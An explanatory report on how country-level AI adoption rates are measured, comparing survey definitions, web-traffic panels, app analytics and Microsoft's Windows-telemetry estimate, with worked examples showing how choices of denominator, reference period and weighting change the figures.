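# How trustworthy are country-level AI adoption statistics?

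## What an AI adoption figure measures

Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) ranked the United States 21st in the world by the share of its working-age people who use AI. But *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), which drew on surveys of workers and firms, found much wider AI use in the United States than in Europe.

Both results concern an AI adoption rate, which is the share of a stated population that used a stated set of AI products within a stated period. Companies, international bodies and academics publish such rates for countries, and Microsoft's ranking alone covers 147 economies. The two results conflict because the countries above the United States are neither all small nor all outside Europe. In the second quarter of 2026, the United States stood at 33.0%, still 21st, while Ireland, France and Norway were all close to 50%, according to *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%*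 (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Some of the conflict may be error, but some arises because the two figures measure different things, and a reader has to separate out that part before judging the size of the error.

AI adoption figures draw on several kinds of source. Analytics firms record the browsing of groups of people, called clickstream panels, and use it to estimate a website's total visits. Similar firms estimate how many people download and open a phone app. Software makers collect telemetry, the usage records their programs send back, and Microsoft's ranking starts from its own telemetry. AI companies keep logs of activity on their services, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both publish country figures based on those logs. Statistical offices, pollsters and academics ask samples of people whether they use AI. Other surveys ask firms, and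 a "yes" may mean that one employee uses AI or that all of them do.

Any error in an adoption figure carries over into estimates that use it. According to Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026), European Central Bank researchers found that the median worker who uses AI saves three hours a week, or 7.7% of median working time. They also found that 48.8% of workers both use AI and save time with it. Multiplying the two percentages gives a gain of about 3.8% of all working hours. If the share of workers were 40%, the gain would be about 3.1%. The researchers added that saved time raises productivity only if workers use the freed hours to produce more.

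The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, also includes adoption among the indicators of its AI index, and a United Nations scientific panel on AI referred to that index in its preliminary report of July 2026. Small errors can appear when the figures are repeated. The headline on the 凤凰网 article gives the growth in the world rate as 1%, but the rate rose from 17.8% to 18.8%, an increase of one percentage point, or nearly 6%.

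### Five choices and one invented country

Every adoption rate depends on five choices: which products count, how much use counts as adoption, the reference period (the span of time the figure covers), the denominator (the group whose size the statistician divides by), and the rule that assigns a user to a country.

A hypothetical country has 1,000 working-age people (aged 15 to 64), and 700 of them are online. Of those 700, 400 have ever used a chatbot, 300 have used one in the last three months, and 200 in the last month. Another 250 people are under 15 or over 64, and none of them uses a chatbot. Dividing each of the three user counts by the online working-age population, the whole working-age population, or the total population gives nine different adoption rates, from 16% to 57%.

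| Used a chatbot | Share of working-age people | Share of working-age internet users | Share of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the last month | 20% | 28.6% | 16% |
| In the last three months | 30% | 42.9% | 24% |
| Ever | 40% | 57.1% | 32% |

None of the figures in the table is wrong, but someone could publish 16% to show a country falling behind or 57.1% to show a boom.

An adoption figure depends heavily on the reference period, and national surveys use different ones. *Report of the EGH subgroup on measuring artificial intelligence* (2025), from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, compares the questions. The British survey asks about the past month. Brazil, Slovenia and Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, ask about the last three months. Colombia and the United Nations Development Programme ask about the last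 twelve months, and Austria asks whether people have ever used such tools. In the invented country, the British wording would give 20% and the Austrian wording 40%. This gap is wider when a technology is new, because many people have tried it once and stopped, and it narrows as the technology ages and most people who ever used it still do.

The choice of denominator can change countries' rankings as well as their adoption rates. Take a second invented country with the same 1,000 working-age people and the same 200 users in the last month, but with 950 people online. The two countries tie at 20% of working-age people, but the first leads by 28.6% to 21.1% among internet users. Dividing by internet users shows whether connected people take to AI, while dividing by the working-age population shows how far AI has spread. The choice matters most for poor countries, where fewer people are online.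 Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced Microsoft's measure in *Measuring AI Diffusion*. They found that it rises strongly with a country's GDP, but they also saw enough use among connected people in lower-income countries to describe "substantial latent demand". Surveys of workers leave out students, retired people and anyone else without a job, which is reason enough not to expect their results to match a ranking of whole populations.

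AI adoption measures differ widely in which products they count. Microsoft tracks 19 tools, including ChatGPT, the Russian assistant Alice and the Chinese ERNIE Bot, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). A web-traffic measure from the OECD counts only visitors to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, on the ground that people who use other chatbots nearly always use one of these as well. That may be a fair shortcut for the countries the OECD studied, but it would fail in China, where people mostly use domestic services. The Austrian survey gives the translation service DeepL as one of its examples, so an Austrian who uses only DeepL is an AI user in the survey but not under Microsoft's list. If 40 of the invented country's 200 recent users used only a local chatbot that nobody tracks, a rate built from a fixed list would fall from 20%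 to 16%.

The least explained choice in published figures is how much use counts. Microsoft's measure counts anyone who visited a listed tool even once, as long as they had at least 90 minutes of recorded computer activity of any kind that month. A European Commission survey from February and March 2026 used a stricter test and found that about 40% of citizens used generative AI at least weekly, as reported in HTN's *European survey reveals 40 percent using generative AI tools at least weekly*. Suppose 80 of the invented country's 200 recent users opened a chatbot only once. Requiring a second visit would cut the rate to 12%.

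Economists distinguish the extensive margin, which is how many people use AI, from the intensive margin, which is how much each of them uses it. An adoption rate measures only the extensive margin. In a population of 1,000, the rate is 20% whether 200 people each send two messages a month or two hundred. Internet statistics have had the same problem for years. The standard measure counts anyone who went online once in three months as connected, and participants in a July 2026 session recorded in the Global Initiative on the Future of the Internet's *Data & Indicator Lab* (2026) complained that this measure lets states hide inequality behind access figures.

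Surveys can easily assign users to countries because they sample the residents of a place. Website and app data usually depend on IP geolocation, which infers a user's country from the internet address a request comes from. A VPN routes traffic through another server, so the user can appear to be wherever that server is. If 20 of the 200 recent users connect through a server in a neighbouring country, the invented country's rate drops to 18%. The neighbour's count rises by 20, and if it has only 200 working-age people, its rate rises by ten percentage points. The same number of misplaced people therefore changes a small country's rate far more than a large one's. Where Microsoft has too little data on a country, its ranking uses a regional average, so that country's position reflects its neighbours' behaviour.

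Different definitions of use can make adoption figures for the same country hard to compare. A US Census Bureau survey in June 2025 found that 57% of Americans had used AI tools to search, brainstorm, do work or school tasks and more, according to beSpacific's *How many Americans are using AI and how?*, which relays the figure from the data site USAFacts. Microsoft's US figure for the first quarter of 2026, more than half a year later, was 31.3%. The beSpacific summary gives no time limit for "have used", and "AI tools" could include almost anything, so readers can't tell from the two numbers alone whether either is wrong.

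### Hard cases of "use"

Much AI now reaches people in ways that don't fit the invented country's division between people who used a chatbot and people who did not. Eurostat staff listed this among their measurement challenges in slides for an ITU symposium, *Measuring AI uptake in the EU surveys on ICT usage* (2025), because many tools now include AI or claim to, and it is unclear what should count.

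Search engines are the largest case. An ordinary query can return a results page that opens with a paragraph written by a model. If 600 of the invented country's 700 internet users rely on a search engine that does this, then 60% of working-age people read AI output, three times the share who opened a chatbot. Microsoft's list includes Perplexity, an AI search service, but no conventional search engine such as Google Search or Bing, so this use goes uncounted. A clickstream panel records the visit to the search page but may not show whether a summary appeared or whether anyone read it. Counting every such page would raise the adoption rate towards the internet-use rate, and readers could learn little about AI use from it.

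Assistants built into phones and messaging apps cause a less obvious mismatch between surveys and Microsoft's estimates. Brazil's survey names "WhatsApp's Meta AI" among its examples, so a Brazilian who asks it a question can truthfully answer yes. Microsoft's list includes the Meta.ai website, but the company observes use mainly on Windows desktops and tablets, then scales the result up to allow for mobile devices. Its estimate therefore reflects WhatsApp questions typed on phones only to the extent that desktop use predicts them. The mismatch will be widest in countries where people rely on phones and messaging apps and own few computers.

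Other products call a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. Suppose a bank in the invented country adds a help window that passes customers' questions to a model abroad, and 300 customers use it. None of them visits an AI company's site, so a traffic panel and a list of 19 tools both miss them. The AI company receives the requests, but it may log them all under one customer, the bank, and under whichever country houses the bank's server.

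An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task over many steps, sometimes for hours after its owner has left. The measurement scheme in *Adoption Telemetry* (2026), a paper on AI use inside organisations, assumes that a human starts each interaction, which the paper acknowledges "holds unevenly" across present systems. Agents can make counts of activity too high and counts of people too low. Suppose the invented country's 200 users send 50 requests each in a month, for a total of 10,000. If one of them, an engineer, has an agent that makes another 10,000 requests overnight, the country's activity per head doubles but its number of users stays the same. A person who benefits from an agent that a colleague set up may never be counted as a user.

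### The work on an official indicator

Statisticians have dealt with questions like these before, for internet and mobile phone use. The ITU convenes an expert group that maintains the household survey questions that countries have agreed on. In September 2024 Eurostat presented its work on AI questions to that group, which then set up a subgroup on AI. ITU's *Terms of Reference 2025* (2025) describes the subgroup's task. The subgroup met online five times between March and July 2025 and delivered its report that August.

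The subgroup defined AI as technologies that imitate logical reasoning, learning, planning and creativity, and that let a system perceive its surroundings and solve problems to reach a goal. Statistics Austria had adapted this definition from a European Union one. It is meant for people who design questionnaires and train interviewers, and the subgroup did not want respondents to see it. Members had found that broad questions such as "Have you used AI?" work badly, because people are unsure what qualifies and underreport. They recommended asking about specific activities, such as getting information from a chatbot or generating an image, or about areas of life, such as education and work. Activities are easier to recognise but go out of date as products change. Areas of life stay stable, but people may not connect them with AI unless the question gives examples. The subgroup left the choice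 open until countries had run cognitive tests, in which researchers check how trial respondents understand a question.

For the hard cases, the subgroup said surveys should ask about conscious use, where the respondent knows that the tool is AI. The rule is practical because people can't report use they didn't notice, but the members acknowledged that it limits what a household survey can find out. It also means that a search company could raise a country's adoption rate by starting to label its summaries "AI", without anyone changing what they do. The subgroup partly allowed for this by listing awareness of AI as a separate indicator. Its other priorities were use itself, frequency of use, the domain of use and the specific activity. Asking about frequency would give surveys some measure of how much people use AI, as well as whether they use it.

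Existing national survey questions do not closely follow this model. The Korean survey asks which areas of AI-based services people "know or have experience in", which mixes knowledge with use. The British survey comes closest to the conscious-use rule, because it asks to what extent people have "chosen" to use AI in their daily lives.

The full expert group accepted the recommendations at a meeting in September 2025, though the ITU (2025) summary notes concerns about adding questions to an already long questionnaire. The group extended the subgroup's mandate and asked it to assess whether AI indicators could join the core set of household indicators. A second report, ITU's *EGH subgroup on measuring the use of AI through household surveys* (2026), followed in August 2026. The next month, ITU's *WTIS-26 Programme* (2026) still described AI use in household surveys as an emerging priority,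 and ITU's *EGTI/EGH Meetings Programme* (2026) scheduled an hour on the subject and a separate session on updating ITU's survey manual. In early December, the document list for those meetings, ITU's *2026 Annual Meetings of the Expert Groups on Telecommunication/ICT Indicators* (2026), included no summary of the experts' decisions.

Official statistics on AI use exist for richer countries but not for the world as a whole. ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, cites OECD data showing that 36.8% of individuals in member countries used generative AI in 2025, with figures of over 75% for students and 14% for people aged 55 to 75. The ITU's ICT Development Index for 2026 scores 159 economies on ten indicators, but those named in CADE's *ITU report says global connectivity is improving, but gaps remain* all concern connectivity, from household internet access to data traffic and affordability.

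That may change, because the international core list of more than 50 technology indicators, endorsed by the UN Statistical Commission, is under review and open for revision. Participants at the July 2026 session favoured adding AI adoption and use, among other additions, although organisers reminded them that any proposal has to be comparable between countries. The review's findings go to the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development in 2027. Even if that commission welcomes an AI indicator, national offices will still have to add the question to their surveys and collect answers before a worldwide official series can begin.

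## Website traffic panels and app analytics

No worldwide official series exists yet, so researchers who want monthly figures for most countries often use website traffic estimates. The World Bank uses estimates from the analytics firm Semrush, and the OECD uses estimates from its competitor Similarweb. Both firms estimate how many visits and visitors a website gets, and sell these figures mostly to marketers comparing a site with its rivals. The estimates appeal to AI researchers because Similarweb releases each month's figures by the tenth of the next month and Semrush covers almost every economy. But neither firm can count visits to ChatGPT directly, because only OpenAI holds the logs.

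### From recorded browsing to visitors by country

Similarweb starts from four kinds of data. Its clickstream panel consists of people who use its consumer products, which send back anonymous records of the sites and apps each device visits. Millions of websites and apps share counts from their own analytics software, such as Google Analytics. Partners such as internet providers and advertising platforms supply further records of behaviour. The firm also collects public information from web pages and adds census figures such as national population. Semrush gets its clickstream records from outside data providers and says in *See the full market landscape before your next move* that the panel has more than 200 million people in over 190 countries.

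Both firms then clean the records. Semrush uses a machine-learning model to remove anomalies and checks the rest against its own databases of links and search results for each country and device. It also drops people with very weak activity patterns; its example is an American who goes online once a month. That rule probably has little effect in the United States, but in a country where many people go online rarely, it could remove a large group who are also unlikely to use a chatbot, which would raise the estimated adoption rate.

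The firm then scales the panel up to the population. Suppose a panel has 10,000 members in a country with 10 million web users, so each member stands for 1,000 people. If 1,500 members open ChatGPT in a month, the raw projection is 1.5 million visitors. The firm can test such projections on partner sites, where it has the owner's visitor count. If the projections are 20% too low, it divides by 0.8 and reports 1.875 million. Real models make many such adjustments at once, and these work for ChatGPT only if the panel captures about the same share of its visitors as it does of visitors to partner sites.

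Both firms describe these stages in general terms and keep the trained models secret. Their descriptions omit each country's panel size, the weights and the margin of error, and other researchers can't rerun the work. The World Bank's *README for Reproducibility Packages* says the Semrush data behind the bank's study are proprietary, so checking the results requires a Semrush subscription.

Semrush uses IP geolocation to assign visits to countries. Similarweb also uses other signals, such as networks and device codes. According to its *Country Filter FAQs*, Similarweb credits all of a person's visits in a day to the country of the first visit, which limits the error if the person turns on a VPN later that day.

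Adoption rates use unique visitors, an analytics firm's estimate of the distinct users of a site in a month. Similarweb's *Unique Visitors* defines them as individuals, but the method it describes gives each device one ID and adds desktop and mobile visitors without removing the overlap. Someone who opens ChatGPT on a laptop and in a phone's browser therefore counts as two visitors. Similarweb also sells a "deduplicated audience" figure that aims to count people across devices, but *View Deduplicated Audience* explains that this is itself an estimate, from a linear regression fitted to a learning set.

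### ChatGPT's reach by national income

The widest study of this kind is the World Bank's *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (Liu, Huang and Wang, 2025). It uses Semrush's monthly estimates, up to May 2025, of each country's traffic to the 60 most visited websites built for generative AI. It leaves out general platforms with AI features, such as Bing and Notion. It calculates adoption rates for ChatGPT alone, which drew 77% of all visits to the 60 sites, by dividing ChatGPT's unique visitors by the number of internet users in each group of countries.

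| Country group | ChatGPT users as a share of internet users, April 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| High-income | 17.3% | 24.3% |
| Upper-middle-income | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Lower-middle-income | 3.9% | 4.7% |
| Low-income | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| World | 7.2% | 9.5% |

The rate in high-income countries is about 36 times the rate in low-income countries. Counting the same person on several devices probably widens the gap, because people in rich countries own more devices, but it is very unlikely to account for a gap this large.

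The figure for upper-middle-income countries is harder to interpret because of China, where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT. Liu and colleagues estimate that the group made 1 billion visits in April 2025, at 7.83 visits per user, which gives about 128 million users. If those users are 5.8% of the group's internet users, the group has about 2.2 billion internet users, which is plausible only if it includes China. If China accounts for half of them, the rate in the other upper-middle-income countries is closer to 12% than 6%. The near tie between the two middle-income groups in the table would then reflect OpenAI's choice of markets more than people's interest in AI.

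In low-income countries, the same arithmetic gives only about 800,000 ChatGPT users among some 120 million internet users. If Semrush's panel covered one in a thousand of those internet users, it would include about 800 ChatGPT users across some two dozen countries, or around 30 in each. That might be enough for a figure covering the whole group, but a figure for a single country would change a great deal if ten more ChatGPT users happened to join the panel.

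The World Bank researchers have checked Semrush's estimates against other data. In an earlier paper with the same title, Liu and Wang (2024) found that ChatGPT's traffic and Google Trends, an index of how often people search for a term, rose and levelled off together. In conference slides, Liu and Wang (2025) reported a regression across countries and months in which 10% more searches went with about 6% more traffic. They also found that ChatGPT's mobile traffic tracked app downloads after May 2023, and that Similarweb's data showed similar patterns.

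These checks are good evidence that Semrush gets the timing of growth right, but much weaker evidence for the adoption rates. Google Trends sets each country's peak at 100, so a country with 2% adoption and one with 40% can have identical curves. App downloads count new installs, so they reveal little about how many people were already using the website. Similarweb does publish levels, but it relies on the same kind of data as Semrush. If people who let software record their browsing are also keener on chatbots, both firms will overstate adoption, and comparing their figures won't expose the error. Liu and colleagues describe the checks as showing strong consistency in levels as well as trends, but none of the checks they list uses OpenAI's own user count or a survey.

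### Singapore at 63%

In *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, the OECD uses Similarweb data to count visitors to the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites in 37 countries from February 2024 to March 2026. The OECD.AI team counted people who visited more than one of the sites only once, then divided each country's unique visitors by its total population. The average rate rose from about 18% in January 2025 to 28% in January 2026. Singapore had the highest rate throughout, rising from 36% to 63%.

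The Singapore figure is hard to accept as a share of people. The denominator includes infants and the very old, and the numerator excludes anyone who uses only an app. If children and people over 65 make up 30% of a population and a fifth of them visit a chatbot's website each month, they contribute six percentage points. The other 57 points would have to come from the remaining 70%, so 81% of that group would have to visit a chatbot in a web browser every month. That 81% would not include adults who use only an app.

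Double-counting people who use two devices is an easier explanation. If 40 out of 100 residents use a chatbot, 17 on one device and 23 on two, the site gets visits from 63 devices. The OECD.AI team's method adjusts for people who visit more than one chatbot, but its description doesn't mention adjusting for people who use a second device. Travellers, and people abroad who connect through a server in Singapore, may also raise the count slightly.

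So the safest reading of the figure is about 63 visiting devices for every 100 residents. Singapore's place in the ranking may still be right, because a country with that many devices on chatbot websites almost certainly has a lot of chatbot users. The growth rate is more doubtful, because the measure can change when the number of users doesn't. It rises when someone who used ChatGPT only at the office starts using it at home as well, and falls when someone moves from the website to the app.

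### Missing apps, missing Baidu users and missing countries

The OECD.AI team leaves out apps, which matters most where people go online mainly by phone. The World Bank's data include some app activity, but only where Semrush observes it. Liu and Wang found that less than half of ChatGPT's traffic came from mobile devices in 2024, compared with more than 80% for Google and YouTube. They also found that traffic fell about 40% at weekends, and concluded that people used ChatGPT mainly for work and study. That may well be right, but a panel that captures browser use better than app use would show some of the same pattern even if people used the app all weekend.

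Coverage of China is worse. Semrush's estimates are most accurate for traffic that comes through Google and weak for traffic from Baidu, the main Chinese search engine. Liu and Wang's own example is the clearest. Semrush estimated 1.5 million visits to Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2024, while Baidu reported more than 200 million users the next month. Companies can define "user" broadly in their announcements, but no plausible definition explains a gap that large. Similarweb collects some data from China, but China is not among its 58 country filters.

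Small countries drop out of the data because the panel has too few members there. The OECD.AI team, using Similarweb, had too little data for Costa Rica, Estonia, Iceland, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, Senegal and Slovenia. Even in larger countries it had gaps for less popular chatbots, and it left Claude out of its February 2024 age breakdown for Austria, Denmark, New Zealand, Norway and Saudi Arabia. Yet Liu and colleagues, using Semrush, ranked two of the countries missing from the OECD.AI data, Luxembourg and Lithuania, in the world's top three for ChatGPT visits per internet user, along with Singapore. Semrush may have better coverage there, or it may publish estimates that Similarweb would withhold.

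### Revised histories and a new web address

Analytics firms revise their past figures as well as their current ones. Semrush has told customers that a new model, which processes data daily instead of monthly, may change its earlier estimates. Similarweb's *New Data Version* describes an update that added 30 million websites, filtered out more automated traffic and recalibrated the estimates to a new version of Google Analytics. Some revisions affect only certain countries. Similarweb's *Expanding Our Direct Measurement* warned that data from new partner sites might raise the firm's estimates of desktop visits in the UK and Japan. A researcher comparing downloads from before and after that change could mistake the revision for unusually fast growth in AI use in those two countries.

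The two World Bank papers show how large the revisions can be, because both cover spring 2024 and the second uses data extracted afresh in June 2025.

| Chatbot | Million visits in March 2024, from Liu and Wang | Million visits in April 2024, from Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 2,343 | 2,093 |
| Gemini | 133 | 118 |
| Claude | 32 | 47 |
| Kimi | 1.3 | 11.4 |
| Ernie Bot | 1.5 | 6.8 |
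| Doubao | 0.3 | 1.9 |

The figures are for adjacent months, so some of the change may be real, and Kimi, a Chinese chatbot, could have grown quickly that spring. But all three Chinese products rose at least fourfold while ChatGPT and Gemini fell, which looks more like a change in Semrush's coverage of China. Liu and colleagues wrote that revisions usually keep the same order of magnitude, which is true for the large American chatbots but not for some of the Chinese ones.

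The revisions also lowered the estimate of ChatGPT's monthly users in April 2024 by 22%, from 500 million in Liu and Wang's slides to 391 million in the later paper. The trend changed less. The first paper described a plateau from mid-2023, and the revised series also shows little growth, from 378 million users in April 2023 to 391 million in April 2024. One of the first paper's main results, that middle-income economies made more than half of all ChatGPT visits in March 2024, did not hold in the revised data, which put their share at about 45% in April 2024. Part of that shift may come from the World Bank moving some countries into the high-income group between the two papers.

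ChatGPT's change of web address in May 2024 caused a separate problem, because Similarweb treats a new address as a new site and does not transfer the old site's history. Similarweb may record a visit to both addresses if the browser does the redirecting, but probably records only the final one if the server does. Liu and colleagues found that the change temporarily duplicated traffic, so they compared April 2024 with April 2025 and avoided the months in between. The OECD.AI team needed a monthly series, so it joined the old address's visitor counts to the new one's. This can hide a jump, but any error in matching the two series affects every comparison between later months and early 2024.

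### Tests against site owners' own counts

*Measuring user interactions with websites* (Jansen, Jung and Salminen, 2022) compared Similarweb's traffic estimates with site owners' Google Analytics counts for 86 websites over a year. It reported that Similarweb's figures were 19.4% lower for visits and 38.7% lower for unique visitors. The paper's totals imply larger gaps. Similarweb estimated 1,060 million visits against Google's 1,704 million (38% lower) and 439 million unique visitors against 835 million (47% lower).

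The test probably made Similarweb look more accurate than it would on an ordinary site, for two reasons. All the sites had given Similarweb access to their Google Analytics accounts, so the firm may have trained its models on some of the same counts that the test treated as correct. The researchers also dropped five sites where the two sources differed by orders of magnitude. However, Google Analytics counts browser cookies rather than people, so someone who uses three browsers counts as three users. Part of Similarweb's shortfall may therefore be due to overcounting by Google Analytics.

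Other comparisons found errors of similar size, though not always in the same direction. *The Web unpacked* (2024) cites a Czech comparison of 485 sites in which Similarweb's visit counts differed from those of NetMonitor, a national measurement service, by 42% on average. Jansen and colleagues note that Similarweb's figures were too high in that comparison. *User First Intelligence* (Pagadala, 2026) cites a test of traffic estimates for 1,635 sites against Google's search data. The typical error was 49.5% for the analytics firm Ahrefs and 68.4% for Semrush. Ahrefs ran the test itself, and it covered only visits from search engines, so it is a rough guide to Semrush's panel estimates.

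Traffic estimates rank websites well, but they may not rank countries' AI adoption rates as well. Jansen and colleagues found rank correlations of about 0.95 for visits and 0.97 for unique visitors, and the Czech comparison found 0.96. However, Jansen's sites ranged from about 2,000 to 292 million visits a month. Over such a range, an estimate can be wrong by half and still put nearly every site in the right order. Adoption rates in rich countries often differ by less than a factor of two, so errors of that size could put those countries in the wrong order.

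Pagadala compared two commercial platforms' traffic estimates for twelve sections of one American telecoms company's website. The platforms agreed on which section was larger in 60 of 66 pairs, but in only 9 of the 15 pairs where the sections were within a factor of three of each other. Chance alone would have produced agreement in 7 or 8 of those 15. The estimates for one newly launched section differed by a factor of between 7.5 and 27.

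The tests above check estimates for whole sites or sections of sites. They don't check how well a firm divides one site's visitors among countries, which a country ranking depends on. A ranking compares the same site everywhere, so an error that affects ChatGPT equally in all countries cancels out. Errors that differ by country, such as those from the make-up of the panel or the share of people who use the app, do not cancel.

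The estimates also respond slowly to sudden changes. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Do Third-Party Web Traffic Estimates Preserve Causal Variation?*, examined Similarweb's daily estimates of clicks from Google and Bing to 7,791 popular websites. Google had a worldwide disruption on 1 May 2024, and Bing was down for several hours on 23 May, but the estimates showed no clear drop on either day. The firm may smooth its estimates by mixing the latest data with a prediction from the past. If each counts for half and true visits fall by 40%, the reported figure falls by only 20%. The firm may also borrow information from related series when data are thin. If it does this across countries, a small country's reported growth would partly reflect growth elsewhere. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan recommend the data for benchmarking and description, but advise against using them to estimate the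 effects of an event. The same problem would affect a study of whether a new law or a price cut changed AI use in one country.

### A panel with known members

Researchers can inspect some panels more closely. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) uses raw browsing records from Comscore, an American firm that gives households free software or other rewards for letting it track their computers. The records cover more than 200,000 households between 2021 and 2024. The share that had ever opened ChatGPT's website rose from 9.3% in the last quarter of 2023 to 16.3% a year later.

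Because the researchers had the household records, they could compare the panel with a census survey of internet-using households, and they found it far from representative. People aged 45 to 54 headed 38.6% of the panel's households, against 17.7% in the census data. Households with incomes below $40,000 made up 43% of the panel and 24% of the census group, and those with incomes above $200,000 were also over-represented. Blank and colleagues reweighted the panel to match the census on age and income together. On average, a household headed by someone aged 45 to 54 therefore counts as a little less than half a household, and one headed by someone aged 25 to 34 counts as more than one and a half.

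Reweighting can't correct for traits the researchers did not record. A household that accepts tracking software in exchange for free programs may differ from its neighbours in ways that affect AI use. The panel also misses phones and work computers, and Blank and colleagues acknowledge that their figures probably understate total use. A Pew Research Center survey found that 23% of American adults had used ChatGPT by February 2024, more than twice the Comscore rate of a few months earlier. Use at work and on phones probably explains much of that difference.

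Semrush's figure for high-income countries was 17.3% of internet users in April 2024 alone, which is higher than the share of American households that had ever used ChatGPT on a home computer by the end of that year. Both figures can be right because they cover different devices, and one counts households while the other counts visitors. But the choice of which devices to cover and whom to count can evidently change an adoption rate as much as a year of growth does.

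### App downloads and active users

App analytics could fill part of the gap that website panels leave. Market-data firms such as Sensor Tower estimate how many people download and use each app in each country. Apple and Google publish app rankings but not exact daily downloads, so an analytics firm collects true download counts from developers who agree to share them and fits a curve that links rank to downloads. If the shared counts for one country show 20,000 downloads a day for the app ranked 10th and 2,000 for the app ranked 100th, the fitted curve would give an app ranked 30th about 6,700.

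The method works worst at the top of the chart, where popular chatbots often are. Few partner apps rank that high, so the firm must extend the curve beyond its data. An app already ranked first stays first if its downloads double, so its rank can't show the growth. Downloads don't measure current use either, because people delete apps, stop opening them or reinstall them on new phones. To estimate active users, firms use panels of devices whose software records which apps people open, and these panels share the weaknesses of website panels.

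App installs are especially hard to estimate in China. Google's app store does not operate in mainland China, and Android users get apps from stores run by phone makers such as Huawei and Xiaomi and by internet companies such as Tencent, so there is no single Android chart to work from. One shortcut is to extrapolate from Apple's store. Suppose 20% of a country's phones are iPhones and the estimate for iPhones is 5 million installs. The total is 25 million if Android owners install the app at the same rate, but 15 million if they install it half as often. The two rates are unlikely to be equal, since iPhone owners tend to be richer.

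An installed app may also go unused. Similarweb's *Research 101* defines install penetration as the percentage of devices in a market that have an app installed, so it doesn't measure use. The gap between installs and use grows when the app comes with the phone, and Liu and Wang noted in 2024 that Apple and Samsung had begun to build generative AI into their products. If a phone maker adds an assistant to 3 million of a country's 10 million phones through a software update, install penetration reaches 30%, possibly before anyone has used the assistant. Active-user counts are better, but they can still include people who opened the assistant by accident.

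Many people use both a chatbot's website and its app, so adding app users to website visitors counts them twice. Suppose that 28 of every 100 residents visit the website and 25 use the app, and that both figures are accurate counts of people. The number of users could be as low as 28, if every app user also visits the website, or as high as 53, if none does. Similarweb sells a combined figure with the overlap removed, but the firm has to estimate that overlap, and in this example the estimate could change the adoption rate by up to 25 percentage points.

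## Device telemetry scaled up to whole populations

Microsoft's AI User Share, the estimate behind the ranking of 147 economies, starts from the telemetry of Windows computers. According to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026), the records come from over 1 billion Windows devices, a far larger base than any clickstream panel. But Microsoft receives telemetry only from users who agree to share diagnostic data, and the records contain little information about phones or Macs. Because it has little data on phones, Microsoft uses an assumption to account for people who use AI on both a phone and a computer. Misra and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, explain how the company turns these partial records into a national rate. They give the formulas but not each country's inputs, so a worked example needs invented ones.

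### The share of Windows users and the 90-minute threshold

The calculation starts with the share of a country's Windows users who visited any of the 19 listed AI tools, even once. One is Microsoft's Copilot, which comes with many Windows computers, so some of those single visits may be accidental clicks.

The threshold of 90 minutes a month counts all recorded activity, though readers can easily mistake it for a minimum amount of AI use. Misra and colleagues set it to exclude people who hardly use the computer, because those people would pull the AI rate down. Requiring 90 minutes with a chatbot would defeat that purpose, since anyone who asked only a few short questions a week would become a non-user and pull the rate down. Our World in Data also reads the threshold as applying to all tracked activity.

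The filter raises the result, though. Suppose 1,000 people in a country share their Windows records. Of the 700 who pass the threshold, 280 visited an AI tool, as did 15 of the other 300. The rate is 29.5% without the filter and 40% with it. If the 300 do most of their computing on a phone or another machine, 40% may be closer to the truth. But Microsoft later multiplies this rate by an estimate of how many people have a computer, and the paper describes no such filter for that estimate. Microsoft therefore applies the heavier users' 40% rate to the 300 as well. This inflates the figure most in countries where many people rarely use their computers.

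### The blend towards the global average

In parts of Europe, the vast majority of Windows users refuse to share diagnostic data. Where a country's opt-in rate is below the global average, Microsoft mixes the country's observed rate with the worldwide one:

$$B = a\,u + (1 - a)\,\bar{u}$$

Here *u* is the observed share of the country's Windows users who use AI, *ū* is the global average of that share, and *a* is the country's opt-in rate divided by the global average opt-in rate. A country with an opt-in rate above the average keeps its observed share.

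For example, suppose the global average is 20%, and 40% of a country's observed Windows users use AI. If the country's opt-in rate is 0.4 of the average opt-in rate, the blended share *B* is 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 20%, or 28%.

This step can reorder countries. A neighbour with an observed share of 30% and an average opt-in rate keeps its 30% and moves ahead of the example country, even though its Windows users use AI less. The blend also understates growth. If the example country's observed share rises by five percentage points while the global average rises by one, its blended share rises by only 2.6 points.

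Misra and colleagues justify blending in the global average as protection against noisy or unrepresentative samples. It does reduce noise, but noise depends mainly on the number of people in a sample and hardly at all on their share of the population. In a country with 20 million Windows users, a 10% opt-in rate still gives a sample of two million. The more serious risk is that people who agree to share data use AI more, or less, than people who refuse. The global average doesn't correct for that because it also comes from people who agreed.

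The blend is unlikely to explain why so many European countries rank above the United States. It pulls each country towards the global average but never past it, so a country that is above average after blending was even further above it before. Unless American users also share little data, the blend makes Europe's lead smaller than it was in the raw records.

### The device factor

Microsoft next estimates how many people have a computer. It counts the Windows devices active in a month and divides by Windows' share of all PCs and tablets, which it takes from the web analytics firm StatCounter. Dividing again by the working-age population gives the number of devices per working-age person, *r*. Because *r* can exceed 1 in rich countries, Misra and colleagues rescale it:

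$$F = 0.1 + 0.9 \times \frac{r - r_{\min}}{r_{90} - r_{\min}}$$

*r*<sub>min</sub> is the lowest ratio of any country, and *r*<sub>90</sub> is the 90th percentile. The factor *F* rises from 0.1 for the country with the lowest ratio to 1 at the 90th percentile, where Misra and colleagues cap it.

If the lowest ratio is 0.02, the 90th percentile is 0.92, and the example country has 0.42 devices per person, its factor is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.40/0.90, or 0.5. Multiplying this by the blended share of 28% gives a desktop rate of 14% of working-age people.

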